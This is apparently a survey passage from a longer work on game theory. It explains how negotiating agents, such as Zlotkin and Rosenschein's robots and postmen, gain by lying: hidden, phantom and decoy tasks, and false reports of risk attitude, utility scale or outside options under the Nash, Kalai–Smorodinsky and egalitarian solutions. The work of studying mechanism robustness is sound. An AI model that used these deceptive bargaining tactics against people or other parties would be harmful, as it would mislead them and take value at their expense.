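Robots whose goals conflict might toss a coin and let the winner pursue its goal alone. Let p be the probability that A wins, let w1 and w2 be the worths of the two goals, and let c1 and c2 be their stand-alone costs. The expected utilities are p(w1 − c1) and (1 − p)(w2 − c2). Their product is largest at p = 1/2, whatever the worths and costs are, so A can't improve its odds by claiming a lower worth.

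This changes when the loser of the coin toss also has to work. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, A wants to reverse the stack of blocks in slot 2 and leave the stack in slot 1 as it is, and B wants the opposite. Either robot alone would need 8 operations, but two robots working together can reverse a stack with 2 operations each. They agree to toss a coin and then pursue the winner's goal together. Each robot does 2 operations whether it wins or loses, so if A wins with probability p, its expected gain is 8p − 2 and B's is 8(1 − p) − 2. If both are honest, they toss a fair coin and each has an expected gain of 2.

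Suppose A claims that it would be just as happy with the white block by itself in slot 2, which it could achieve without B at a cost of 6. Its claimed gain is then 6p − 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set this equal to B's gain and get p = 4/7, at which both robots appear to gain 1 3/7. A's real gain is 8 × 4/7 − 2, or 2 4/7. They call this lie an "interference decoy". The robots never carry out the invented alternative, because reversing the stack together has a lower cost.

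Whatever the odds, the robots achieve one goal worth 8 at a total cost of 4, so their real gains always add up to 4. The lie doesn't reduce this total, but it leaves B with 1 3/7 instead of 2. However, odds of 4/7 don't quite follow from the product rule. Raising p increases A's claimed gain at a rate of 6 and reduces B's at a rate of 8, so equal gains no longer give the largest product. The product is largest at p = 13/24, where A really gains 2 1/3 and B gains 1 2/3. A still benefits from the lie, but less than in the published calculation.

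A can also exploit a part of the task the robots agree on. Suppose both want a certain stack reversed, but they want to move the same block to different slots. If they are honest, they reverse the stack together and then toss a fair coin to decide where the block goes. A can pretend to care little about the stack, so that its help looks like a favour to B that deserves better odds in the toss. If this lowers A's apparent stand-alone cost from 10 to 8, the same calculation gives A a 4/7 chance of winning. A's real gain rises from 2 to 2 4/7, and B's falls from 2 to 1 3/7.

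### Pretending not to care

Sometimes robots know each other's goals but not how much those goals matter to each other. Two cars that meet at a narrow bridge can each see where the other is going, but not how long it will wait. A robot can then lie without inventing a goal, by claiming that its real one matters less to it than it does.

In the compromise example, the goals were worth 6 and 3 and the joint plan required 8 units of work. If the robot whose goal is worth 6 claims that it is worth 5, its expected work falls from 5.5 to 5. It then gains 1, the entire benefit of the deal, and the other robot gains nothing. The outcome is still Pareto optimal. But if it claims 4, the claims add up to 7, less than the work required, so the robots do nothing. The risk of losing the deal is greater if both robots understate what their goals are worth, as buyers and sellers also find.

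Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant mechanism for this problem. In both, the robots know each other's stand-alone costs and declare their worths at the same time. If both declare more than their stand-alone costs, they divide the work according to the formula. If only one does, that robot can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or pursue its own goal alone. The mechanisms differ only if both robots declare less than their stand-alone costs. The strict mechanism then ends the negotiation, while the tolerant one still allows a deal if the declared worths cover the cost of the joint plan.

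Suppose that the joint plan costs 8 and that each robot's stand-alone cost is also 8, as in the example of the looser goal, but that each goal is now worth 10. If both robots are honest, each bears a cost of 4. If A declares a worth of 8 and B declares 10, A bears only 3. B has the same reason to declare 8, and if both do so, each bears 4 again. Neither wants to declare less than 8, because the other could then dictate the terms. The robots still make a deal when both declare 8, but neither gains from lying. These declarations are an equilibrium under both mechanisms.

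Suppose that each goal is worth only 5. Neither robot would pursue its goal alone, but together they would accept a cost of up to 10 for a plan that costs 8. The strict mechanism prevents this deal, because neither robot can declare more than 8 without overstating its worth. The tolerant mechanism allows it, and if both robots are honest, each bears a cost of 4 and gains 1. But if A declares 3 and B declares 5, A bears 3 and gains 2, while B bears 5 and gains nothing. If both declare 3, they lose the deal. The strict mechanism is therefore stable but inefficient here, since no lie helps but the robots miss a worthwhile deal, while the tolerant mechanism is efficient as long as they don't understate their worth so much that the deal fails. Zlotkin and Rosenschein think agents may not risk such a lie in practice, since A would have to know B's worth to choose what to declare.

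Of the nine kinds of encounter that Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse, this is the only one in which the two mechanisms give different results. Neither mechanism makes honesty the best policy, because the robots do better to declare the least that will secure a deal. For compromise encounters, Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider a strategy in which both robots declare the same amount above their stand-alone costs, just enough to cover the joint plan. This strategy can fail under both mechanisms. In the example with worths of 6 and 3, the stand-alone costs are 2 each and the plan costs 8, so each robot should declare 4. The robot whose goal is worth 3 can't declare that much, so the declarations add up to only 7 and the robots lose a deal they would have made if both had been honest.

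### Postmen who lie about their letters

A Task Oriented Domain has no side effects. Each agent has a list of tasks that it could complete alone, whatever the others do, and every set of tasks has a known cost. In the 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine two postmen who must deliver letters and return to the post office. Walking one unit of distance costs 1, carrying letters costs nothing, and the postmen can exchange letters before they set out. These encounters are cooperative because meeting can only help the postmen, since each could always deliver his own letters alone.

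A liar has a harder time here than among the blocks, where B achieved A's hidden goal without knowing it. If a postman hides a letter, nobody else will deliver it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three lies:

- **Hidden tasks.** The agent keeps quiet about a letter and delivers it separately.
- **Phantom tasks.** The agent claims to have a letter that doesn't exist and that it couldn't produce if asked to hand it over.
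- **Decoy tasks.** The agent invents a letter but can write one if necessary.

The success of a lie also depends on the kind of deal the agents can make. In a pure deal, they divide the letters between them, using a coin toss only to break ties. In a mixed deal, they divide the letters into two bundles and draw lots for them. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains all the letters and the other is empty. If delivering A's letters alone takes a units of work, delivering B's alone takes b and delivering everything takes C, then A's expected work under a mixed or all-or-nothing deal is (C + a − b)/2. Using all-or-nothing deals doesn't lower the agents' expected utility, though the deliveries may take longer when one postman does them all.

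In the 1989 example, the postmen work on a loop of length 8. A has a letter for the house next to the post office and another for a house three units away in the other direction. B has a letter for the house directly opposite the post office. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 units. If they are honest, they toss a coin and the loser walks round the loop with all the letters, so each saves 4 units on average.

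Suppose A hides the letter for the house next to the post office. Its claimed cost falls to 6, so it would refuse to go to the far side of the loop. Under pure deals, B delivers both of the other letters, and A walks only 2 to deliver the hidden one. A gains 6 and B gains nothing. This is not Pareto optimal, because B could have walked round the loop and delivered the hidden letter on the way, saving A the walk of 2 without walking any further itself.

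Under an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie hurts A. It lowers A's agreed share of the work from 4 to 3, but A walks the loop with a probability of only 3/8 and otherwise has to make a separate trip of length 2. This possible trip adds 1.25 on average, so A's gain falls from 4 to 3.75.

Some lies under pure deals waste no effort. Suppose both postmen have letters for a near mailbox 1 unit from the post office and a far mailbox 2 units away in another direction. Alone, each would walk 6 units to visit both and return. If both are honest, they toss a coin for who goes where. The one sent to the near mailbox gains 4 and the other gains 2, so each expects to gain 3. If A hides its letter for the near mailbox, its claimed cost of working alone is 4, so it would apparently gain nothing by going to the far one. The rule therefore sends A to the near mailbox, where it can also deliver the hidden letter.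 A gains 4 and B gains 2, as if A had won the coin toss.

A can get the same result with a phantom letter, which it claims is for a house 3 units beyond the near mailbox. B won't go there, because the round trip is 8 units and its own deliveries take only 6. A is assigned the near mailbox and the phantom letter, but it turns back at the mailbox and again gains 4. B can't check whether A delivered the phantom letter.

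### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify Task Oriented Domains by how the costs of tasks combine. Let c(X) be the cost of completing a set of tasks X.

- **Subadditive:** c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Combining two sets of tasks never costs more than completing them separately. This is true for the postmen on any map, as long as they have to return to the post office.
- **Concave:** if Y contains all the tasks in X, then adding more tasks Z to Y costs no more than adding them to X. In symbols, c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). The postmen's domain is concave if the map has no loops, and so is a domain of database queries that can reuse each other's results.
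- **Modular:** c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Two sets of tasks save only the cost of what they have in common. An example is sending faxes, where each connection has its own price and extra pages are free.

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The table shows which lies can benefit the liar in each class. It follows the published results except for hidden tasks under all-or-nothing deals, where Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that lying never benefits the liar.

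| Domain | Type of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Only if the liar has the higher stand-alone cost | Not with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Not with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Only if the liar has the higher stand-alone cost | Never pays | Never pays |
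| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Only if the liar has the higher stand-alone cost | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

A penalty works against phantom letters because the lottery may require B to deliver everything, and A can't hand over the phantom letter when B asks for it. A decoy avoids this problem, since A can write the letter when B asks.

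In one example of a profitable decoy, postman A would walk 6 units to deliver its own letters, postman B would walk 4 to deliver its own, and a single round for all the letters takes 7. An honest all-or-nothing deal has A do the round with probability 9/14 and saves each postman 1.5 units on average. If A claims to have another letter, for a house already on its own route, its claimed distance stays at 6. But the best route for all the letters doesn't pass that house, so the claimed full round rises to 9, and the probability that A does it falls to 11/18. When A does the round, it skips the invented stop and walks only 7, so it saves about 1.72 units on average. When B does the round, it walks all 9, wasting 2 units on a pointless letter, so it saves only 0.5 on average.

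A can find such a decoy without knowing B's letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if A knows only that its own tasks take more work than B's, it can invent a task that may improve A's outcome and can never worsen it.

In a concave domain, a decoy can't help A under an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose the decoy adds x to A's claimed cost and y to the cost of the full round. Because the domain is concave, y can't be greater than x. By the formula, A's agreed share of the work rises by (x + y)/2, which is at least y. A saves at most y by skipping the decoy, and only when it does the round, so it can't gain overall. In the profitable example, x was 0 and y was 2. A's agreed share rose by 1, but it saved 2 with probability 11/18, or about 1.22 on average.

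Hidden letters are different because A still has to deliver them. Suppose six mailboxes are each 1 unit from the post office in different directions, so each costs 2 to visit. A and B each have letters for five mailboxes, four of which are on both lists. Each postman would walk 10 alone, and delivering everything costs 12, so if both are honest, each gains 4. If A hides its letter for one of the shared mailboxes, its agreed share of the work falls from 6 to 5, but it has to make a separate trip of length 2 whenever the deal assigns that mailbox to B.

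Under a mixed deal, the postmen might agree that A gets a small bundle that includes the mailbox with the hidden letter with probability 3/4. A then makes the separate trip with probability only 1/4, and its gain rises to 4.5. Under an all-or-nothing deal, A does the full round with probability 5/12 and makes the separate trip with probability 7/12, so its gain falls to about 3.83. This deal removes the advantage of the lie because A can't get a convenient small bundle.

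Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that hiding tasks never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals in any subadditive domain. But the last step of their proof is valid only if A's own tasks take no more work than B's. In the example with six mailboxes, hiding the letter saved A half the work of delivering it, but A had to do all of that work whenever B did the round. Hiding the letter therefore helps A if A does the round more than half the time, and hurts A if it does the round less often than that.

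Suppose A has letters for all six mailboxes and B has letters for two of them. A would walk 12 units alone, B would walk 4, and one round delivering everything takes 12. If both are honest, A does the round with probability 5/6 and each gains 2. If A hides its letter for one of B's mailboxes, A does the round with probability 3/4, so its expected walking on the round falls from 10 to 9. Delivering the hidden letter separately adds 0.5 on average, so A gains 2.5 and B gains 1. A benefits from the lie even though the domain is modular, but the lie adds half a unit to the agents' total expected walking.

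### More than two agents

*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* (Yagodnick and Rosenschein, 1998) extended this analysis to larger groups. The intended application was internet coalitions, such as buyers who form a group to get a discount. Under mixed and all-or-nothing deals, maximising the product of utilities still gives every agent the same gain, and the paper reports that lies benefit the liar in the same cases as with two agents. The exception for hidden tasks therefore applies too. In the mailbox example with n agents, hiding a letter that another agent also has would benefit the liar whenever its chance of doing the full round after the lie was greater than 1/n.

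Splitting gains equally can also give some members of a larger group a reason to exclude another, even when everyone is honest. In Yagodnick and Rosenschein's example, two postmen have letters for the same two addresses and would each walk a distance of 8 alone. A third has a letter for a different address and would walk 6. A single round to all the addresses is 14 long, so together they save 8, and each gains 2 2/3. But the third postman contributes nothing to this saving, because its address is not on the others' route. The other two could leave it out and gain 4 each.

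## Dividing goods by the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The robots could lie about their goals because nobody could see what they wanted. When two agents divide something both want, such as a sum of money, each knows the other wants more of it. But the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also depend on how strongly each agent prefers one share to another, and an agent can lie about that.

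### What caution costs a bargainer

In bargaining theory, the gambles an agent would accept show how strong its preferences are. Suppose A and B are dividing some goods and will get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's utility equals its share. An even chance of everything or nothing is worth 0.5 to either of them. B is risk-neutral, because it also gets 0.5 from a sure half and so is indifferent between the half and the gamble. A is risk-averse, because it gets 0.5 from a sure quarter and so would give up the gamble for any sure share above a quarter.

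In an example from *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003), two agents divide one unit of each of two goods, and both rank bundles by the product of the two amounts. A division is Pareto optimal only if each agent gets the same share of one good as of the other, so A's share, s, is enough to describe any Pareto optimum.

The Nash solution maximises √s × (1 − s), which peaks at s = 1/3. Each agent's maximum utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the two utilities equal, which gives √s = 1 − s and s ≈ 0.382. If both agents are honest, A gets less than half of the goods under both rules.

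A gets less under the Nash solution because it is less willing to risk a breakdown. At an equal split, one more percentage point of the goods would raise B's utility by 2%, so to get it, B would accept a risk of almost 2% that the talks fail. The same percentage point would raise A's utility by 1%, so A would accept only half that risk. The product of the utilities is largest where these two percentages are equal. This happens at s = 1/3, where both are 1.5%. A also gets less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but for a different reason. A's utility rises quickly at first, so it needs a smaller share of the goods than B to reach the same fraction of its maximum gain.

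Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally for two agents under both solutions. An agent does better when its opponent is replaced by one who ranks the outcomes in the same order but is more risk-averse. Nielsen extended the result to larger groups in 1984.

### Pretending to be bolder

A can avoid this penalty by claiming that its utility also equals its share. The two reports are then symmetric, so both solutions split the goods equally.

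| Rule | A's share if honest | A's share after the lie | True utilities if honest (A, B) | True utilities after the lie (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.5 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.50 |

The outcome is still Pareto optimal. Whether one sure outcome is better than another for both agents depends only on how each agent ranks them, and A has not lied about its ranking. If some other division had been better for A and no worse for B, it would also have been so under A's false report, and the rule would not have chosen this one. So as long as the rule picks a sure outcome, a lie about strength of preference alone can only move the result along the true Pareto frontier.

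Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, presents the same numbers as a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. The table shows the tariff the Nash solution selects for each pair of claims.

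| | Union claims 1 − t | Union claims √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims t | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Country claims √t | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever the other side claims, the country gets the highest tariff by claiming the utility function t, and the Union gets the lowest by claiming 1 − t. Both therefore claim to be risk-neutral, and the tariff is 1/2. The Union could also claim 2(1 − t), but the tariff would be the same because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility.

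Crawford and Varian proved the general version of this result in 1979. If two agents divide a single good by the Nash solution and may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences, each has a dominant strategy of claiming to be risk-neutral, meaning that this is its best choice whatever the other claims. A deceiver here doesn't need to know anything about the other agent, unlike the firm on the road, which had to know its partner's goal. Kannai proved a similar result for several goods when everyone knows how each agent ranks the bundles.

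If both agents follow this strategy, they split the good equally, however risk-averse they really are. Gómez points out that this favours the more risk-averse agent. B was already risk-neutral, so it can't gain by lying, while A can raise its share from a third to a half.

### A guarantee of half

A's lie gets it only half of the goods, because both solutions give each agent at least half of the largest gain it reports, a property economists call midpoint domination. By the agents' reports, each does at least as well as it would from a coin toss that lets the winner choose its favourite outcome.

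To prove this for the Nash solution, set both disagreement utilities to zero. Suppose the solution gives utility u to one agent and w to the other. Let a be the most the first agent could get from any agreement that leaves neither below zero. Now suppose they agree on a gamble that gives the first agent its favourite outcome with a small probability p and otherwise keeps the Nash outcome. The first agent's utility becomes u + p(a − u). The other agent's utility is at least (1 − p)w, because the first agent's favourite outcome leaves it with no less than zero. The product of the two utilities is therefore at least

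uw + pw(a − 2u) − p²w(a − u).

If a were greater than 2u, this would exceed uw for a small enough p. But the Nash solution has the largest possible product, so u must be at least half of a.

The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is shorter. A coin toss between the two agents' favourite outcomes gives each agent at least half of its maximum gain. The solution gives both agents the largest fraction of their maximum gains that they can get at once, so this fraction can't be less than half.

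The egalitarian solution offers no such guarantee. On the frontier 2u1 + u2 = 12, it gave agent 2 only 4 out of a possible 12.

Midpoint domination protects an honest party from lies about strength of preference. If B is honest, it gets at least half of the goods under the Nash solution, however risk-averse A claims to be. If A is honest, it gets a utility of at least 0.5, but a sure quarter of the goods would give it that much. The guarantee is therefore worth less to a risk-averse agent.

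### Pretending to love risk

Crawford and Varian's result depends on the limit on reports. Gómez sees no reason why an agent willing to lie should only claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral. It could also claim to be risk-loving, meaning that it would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the goods than be certain of getting half.

*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2008) gives an example of the effect of such a report. Two players divide a cake. One player's utility equals its share, and the other's equals the square of its share. If they can agree only on sure shares, the second player, who is risk-loving, gets 66.7% of the cake under the Nash solution and 61.8% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

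A risk-neutral player could get the same shares by pretending to love risk, and under the Nash solution it could get much more. It would get 90% if it claimed that its utility was the ninth power of its share. Midpoint domination doesn't prevent this because the proof assumes that the players can agree on gambles, and here they can't. If they could, the Nash solution would choose a coin toss for the whole cake in Zhang and Zhang's example. The coin toss gives each player an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for the best sure division. A risk-neutral liar would then get half the cake on average, the same as if it had been honest.

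Under Gómez's rule, the agents toss a coin for all the goods if their reported utilities imply that some gamble would be better for both than a sure division. Otherwise, the Nash solution applies. In the example with the square root, B can gain by claiming that its utility is the square of its share. It then appears to need about 71% of the goods to get half of its maximum gain, so by midpoint domination, any agreement under the Nash solution must give it at least that much. A can get the remaining 29% by reporting a utility of 1 − (1 − s)². Its only alternative is to make a report that leads to the coin toss. A takes the 29%, which is worth 0.54 to it, because the coin toss is worth only 0.5. If both had been honest, A would have got a third.

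B can push A's share no lower than 25%, because A would then prefer the coin toss, and A can get no more than 50%, because B would then prefer it. Gómez proves that every share for A from 25% to 50% results from some equilibrium, and that each of these outcomes is Pareto optimal. Equal division, which was the only result when agents couldn't claim to love risk, is now the best of these outcomes for A and the worst for B.

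Because there are so many equilibria, the outcome depends on which agent commits to its report first, which made no difference when each agent had a dominant strategy. If B commits first, it can claim a utility that reaches one half only when it gets 75% of the goods, and A can do no better than accept 25%. If A commits first, it can secure half.

Both agents can also claim too much. Suppose A claims that its utility is the square of its share, and B claims that its utility is the cube of its share. They toss the coin, which is truly worth 0.5 to each. If A changed its report to make an agreement possible, B's claim would guarantee B at least 79% of the goods, and A would prefer the coin toss to the remaining 21%. If B changed its report instead, it would get at most 29%, so it would also prefer the coin toss. This is an equilibrium, but it is not Pareto optimal, because an honest Nash agreement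 would have been worth 0.58 to A and 0.67 to B.

### Lying about which goods one wants

When agents divide several goods with different tastes, they can also lie about how they rank bundles. Suppose A and B divide one unit of wine and one of cheese. A mainly wants wine, and its utility is wine^(3/4) × cheese^(1/4). B mainly wants cheese, and its utility is wine^(1/4) × cheese^(3/4). If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives A 75% of the wine and 25% of the cheese, and B gets the rest. Each has a utility of about 0.57.

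If B is honest and A may only submit risk-averse or risk-neutral reports, A's best lie is to report that a unit of wine is worth 5 to it and a unit of cheese 7. The Nash solution then gives A 70% of the wine and about 36% of the cheese. A loses a little wine but gains more than twice as much cheese, so its true utility rises to 0.59, while B's falls to 0.53. A behaves like a large buyer who hides how much it wants a good to keep the price down.

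This outcome is not Pareto optimal. If B gave A 0.05 units of wine in return for the same amount of cheese, A's utility would rise to 0.60 and B's to 0.54. The rule can't select this trade because, according to A's report, A would lose by it. By lying about the order of its preferences, A has gained at B's expense and also prevented a trade that would benefit both.

### Market outcomes when everyone lies

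If both agents can lie about the order of their preferences, neither has a dominant strategy, since the best lie now depends on what the other reports. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two agents who divide any number of goods and report risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities, along with a way to break ties. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, he proved that every equal-income market allocation for the true preferences is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game.

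An equal-income market allocation is what the agents would buy if they had equal budgets and each good had a price. Each agent buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford, though it can't buy more of a good than exists. The prices are set so that the agents together want exactly what is available. In the example, wine and cheese have the same price, and each agent can afford one unit in total. A buys 0.75 units of wine and 0.25 of cheese, and B does the reverse.

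The agents can reach this allocation by both claiming to value a unit of wine and a unit of cheese equally. Every division that gives each of them one unit in total then looks equally good, and the tie-breaking rule can select the market allocation. By midpoint domination, B's report guarantees B at least one unit in total, whatever A reports. This leaves A with at most one unit, and A's favourite bundle of that size is 0.75 of wine and 0.25 of cheese. A therefore can't gain by changing its report, and by the same argument neither can B.

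With honest reports, the Nash solution happens to give the same division in this example, so A loses the gain it made by lying alone when both agents lie. If A were more risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the one above, honest reports would give it 60% of the wine and only 14% of the cheese. Mutual lying would still lead to the market allocation, which gives A 75% and 25%, because that allocation depends only on how the agents rank bundles. As with a single good, a risk-averse agent can do better when both agents lie than when both are honest, because its risk aversion no longer reduces its share.

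*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends Sobel's theorem to any number of agents who trade goods they already own and keep them if they can't agree. The equilibrium outcomes include the market allocations in which each agent's budget is the value of its own goods. The proof replaces midpoint domination with the weaker condition that, according to their reports, no agents end up worse off than without a deal. If all agents but one report that they value goods in proportion to market prices, this condition guarantees each of them goods worth at least as much as those it brought. The remaining agent can therefore get goods worth at most as much as its own, which is the same limit its market budget would set.

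This argument works for every rule that is Pareto optimal for the reports and leaves no agent worse off than without a deal. Whether the agents adopt the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or even a rule that openly favours one agent makes no difference for these equilibria. The goods each agent owns at the start determine how well it does.

William Thomson reached similar conclusions in 1984 and 1988 for a broader class of allocation rules, in problems where each agent's utility rises in direct proportion to its money. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that equal-income market allocations are also equilibria under a rule that rescales the agents' utilities before adding them up. Lahiri, in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, proved the same for rules that select fair allocations.

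### Equilibria that waste something

Agents who lie may not end up at a market allocation, because there may be other equilibria. Suppose A and B both claim that each good, wine or cheese, is almost useless to them without an equal amount of the other. The Nash solution gives each of them half of both goods. If A now admitted that it wanted more wine, the rule would still treat B as needing a great deal of cheese to make up for losing a little wine. A therefore can't gain by changing its report, and neither can B. But each gets a utility of only 0.5, compared with 0.57 from the market allocation.

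Kıbrıs shows that restricting reports can rule out such equilibria. A linear report assigns a fixed value to each unit of each good, so an agent can't use one to claim that it needs wine and cheese in equal amounts. When two agents trade goods they own and both make linear reports, every equilibrium is a market allocation. He proves the same for larger groups if each agent prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks a good. He suggests that a planner could therefore accept only linear reports. Agents could still lie, but no equilibrium would be wasteful.

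In *Let them cheat!*, Velez and Thomson (2012) found a rule that doesn't need this restriction if the goods are normal, meaning that an agent with a larger budget would not want less of any good. They measure an agent's sacrifice by the size of the set of bundles it prefers to its own. Their rule is a balanced solution that equalises the agents' sacrifices, rather than their gains, at the lowest possible level. The equilibrium outcomes of its distortion game are exactly the equal-income market allocations. If some goods are not normal, other outcomes are possible.

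The theorems describe groups in which everyone may lie. *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market* (Velez, 2015) studies groups that divide objects and money by a market rule, where some agents always tell the truth. The other agents exploit this honesty by coordinating on the market allocations they like best. The honest agents still usually do better than the most they could guarantee themselves regardless of what the others do.

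Linear reports don't solve the problem for public goods, which everyone can use once somebody has paid for them. Suppose two neighbours could build a shared garden at a cost of 1 per square metre, and each square metre is worth 0.6 to each of them. They should build it, because each square metre is worth 1.2 to them together. But if both claim that it is worth only 0.1, the rule can't make either of them pay more than that. A neighbour who told the truth instead would have to pay at least 0.9 per square metre for something worth 0.6 to them, so neither wants to tell the truth, and they build nothing. Kıbrıs gives a general example of this kind, in which the agents stay where they started even though both could gain from producing the public good.

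### How a liar can still take almost everything

Midpoint domination seems to contradict Armstrong's claim that a liar who knows the honest party's preferences can get any outcome that both prefer to the disagreement point. If B is honest and risk-neutral, the Nash solution guarantees B half of the goods, but according to Armstrong, A could leave B with almost nothing.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, explains that the liar does this by claiming to prefer no deal to every outcome except its target. The target is then the only outcome that appears better than no deal for both agents. Midpoint domination still applies, but it guarantees the honest party only half of its largest possible gain from the agreements the liar claims to accept, and the liar shrinks that gain by ruling out the others.

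The liar must claim to dislike the other outcomes enough to make a gamble between them and the target unattractive. Claiming that they are slightly worse than no deal isn't always enough because, as Armstrong notes, the Nash solution may be a gamble between the target and something the honest party likes better.

A short calculation gives the size of the lie. Set both disagreement utilities to zero. Suppose the liar claims a gain of 1 from its target and a loss of K from every other outcome. The honest party values the target at o and its own best outcome at v. If the agents choose this best outcome with probability p and the target otherwise, the product of their reported utilities is

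(1 − p(1 + K)) × (o + p(v − o)).

When p is zero, this product is o. As p rises from zero, the product at first changes at a rate of (v − o) − o(1 + K). If this rate is not positive, no gamble of this kind has a larger product than the target itself. The condition is

K ≥ v/o − 2.

Outcomes that the honest party likes less than its favourite require a smaller claimed loss, so this K is large enough for all of them.

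Suppose A wants 90% of a good, and B is honest and risk-neutral. B values A's target at o = 0.1 and its own best outcome at v = 1, so A must claim a loss K of at least 8. This means claiming that, compared with no deal, B getting everything would be at least eight times as bad for A as getting 90% would be good. To take 99%, A would have to claim a loss of at least 98. If B values A's target at half of v or more, K can be zero or less, so A doesn't have to claim that any outcome is worse than no deal.

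A can tell the same lie more plausibly by inventing an outside offer. Suppose A is also risk-neutral and says that somebody else has offered it something worth 80% of the good. Compared with that offer, getting 90% would be a gain of 10 percentage points, and getting nothing would be a loss of 80, eight times as much. The Nash solution gives A 80% and splits the remaining 20% equally, so A gets 90% and B gets 10%. This satisfies midpoint domination, because B gets half of the 20% that seemed to be available.

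The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result, since each agent appears to get half of its maximum gain. Armstrong considers this a particularly bad failure, because the solution is designed to be fair rather than to maximise anything, and the liar still chooses the outcome. According to the agents' reports, A and B each gain 10 percentage points, but A really gains 90.

The outcome is Pareto optimal, since A and B have divided the whole good. B's protection therefore comes from knowing A's alternatives rather than from the formula. If B knows that A will get nothing without a deal and would prefer any share to nothing, it can reject A's claim and is guaranteed half of the whole good. If B can't check the claim, it is guaranteed only half of the part that A chooses to leave open to bargaining.

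This lie is also risky for A. If B also claims to have an outside offer worth 80%, the two claims add up to more than the whole good, and no division appears acceptable to both. Armstrong observes that when both players lie in this way, they usually end up at the disagreement point. A and B would then get nothing, although any division of the good would have left at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

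## Procedures designed to give equal gains

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each agent at least half of its largest reported gain, but not equal gains. Many people dividing an inheritance or the profits of a joint project would think equal gains fairer. Several procedures are designed to equalise gains, but they can only equalise the gains that the agents report. If a deceiver makes its own gain look smaller than it is, the procedure gives it more to make up the difference.

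### Lies about scale

On the frontier 2u1 + u2 = 12, the egalitarian solution gives two honest agents 4 each. If agent 1 halves all its stated utilities, the frontier appears to be 4u1 + u2 = 12, and the solution gives each agent a stated gain of 2.4. Agent 1's true gain is twice its stated gain, so the true gains are 4.8 for agent 1 and 2.4 for agent 2. The table shows the true gains under all four solutions when agent 2 is honest.

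| Solution | Agent 1 is honest | Agent 1 halves its utility | Agent 1 triples its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4.8, 2.4) | (2.4, 7.2) |
| Utilitarian | (0, 12) | (0, 12) | (6, 0) |
| Nash | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |

A deceiver has to understate its utility under the egalitarian solution, which favours agents that seem to gain little from the deal. It has to overstate its utility under the utilitarian solution, which favours agents that seem to gain a lot. Rescaling its reported utility doesn't change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because they don't depend on the units of utility.

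All the outcomes in the table are Pareto optimal, since rescaling agent 1's utility doesn't change which outcomes it prefers. The egalitarian solution also puts almost no limit on the lie. If agent 1 multiplies its utility by k, it gets 12/(2 + k), which is about 5.7 out of a possible 6 when k is one tenth. Agent 2 then gets about 0.6. Agent 1 can do this without knowing anything about agent 2, and it doesn't risk losing the deal, because both agents still appear to gain.

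Agent 2 can also halve its reported utility, which returns the result to (4, 4). But each agent always does better by claiming a still smaller scale, so the distortion game has no equilibrium unless the rule sets a lower limit on the scale.

In larger groups, too, an agent can gain by understating its utilities. The leximin rule makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) points out that an agent that scales down its utilities gets overwhelming priority under this rule.

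People who bargain without a formula don't necessarily ignore scale, even though a formula can. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) compared agreements reached in a laboratory with the conditions behind the main bargaining solutions. The data supported efficiency and symmetry but contradicted the condition that scale makes no difference.

Procedures for equal gains therefore need a scale that the agents can't stretch. They can measure gains in money, or give every agent the same number of points to allocate.

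### False outside options

Suppose companies A and B can earn 100 together, while A could earn 20 without B and B could earn 30 without A. They agree that each will get the value of its outside option plus half of the remaining surplus. If both are honest, the surplus is 50, so A gets 45 and B gets 55.

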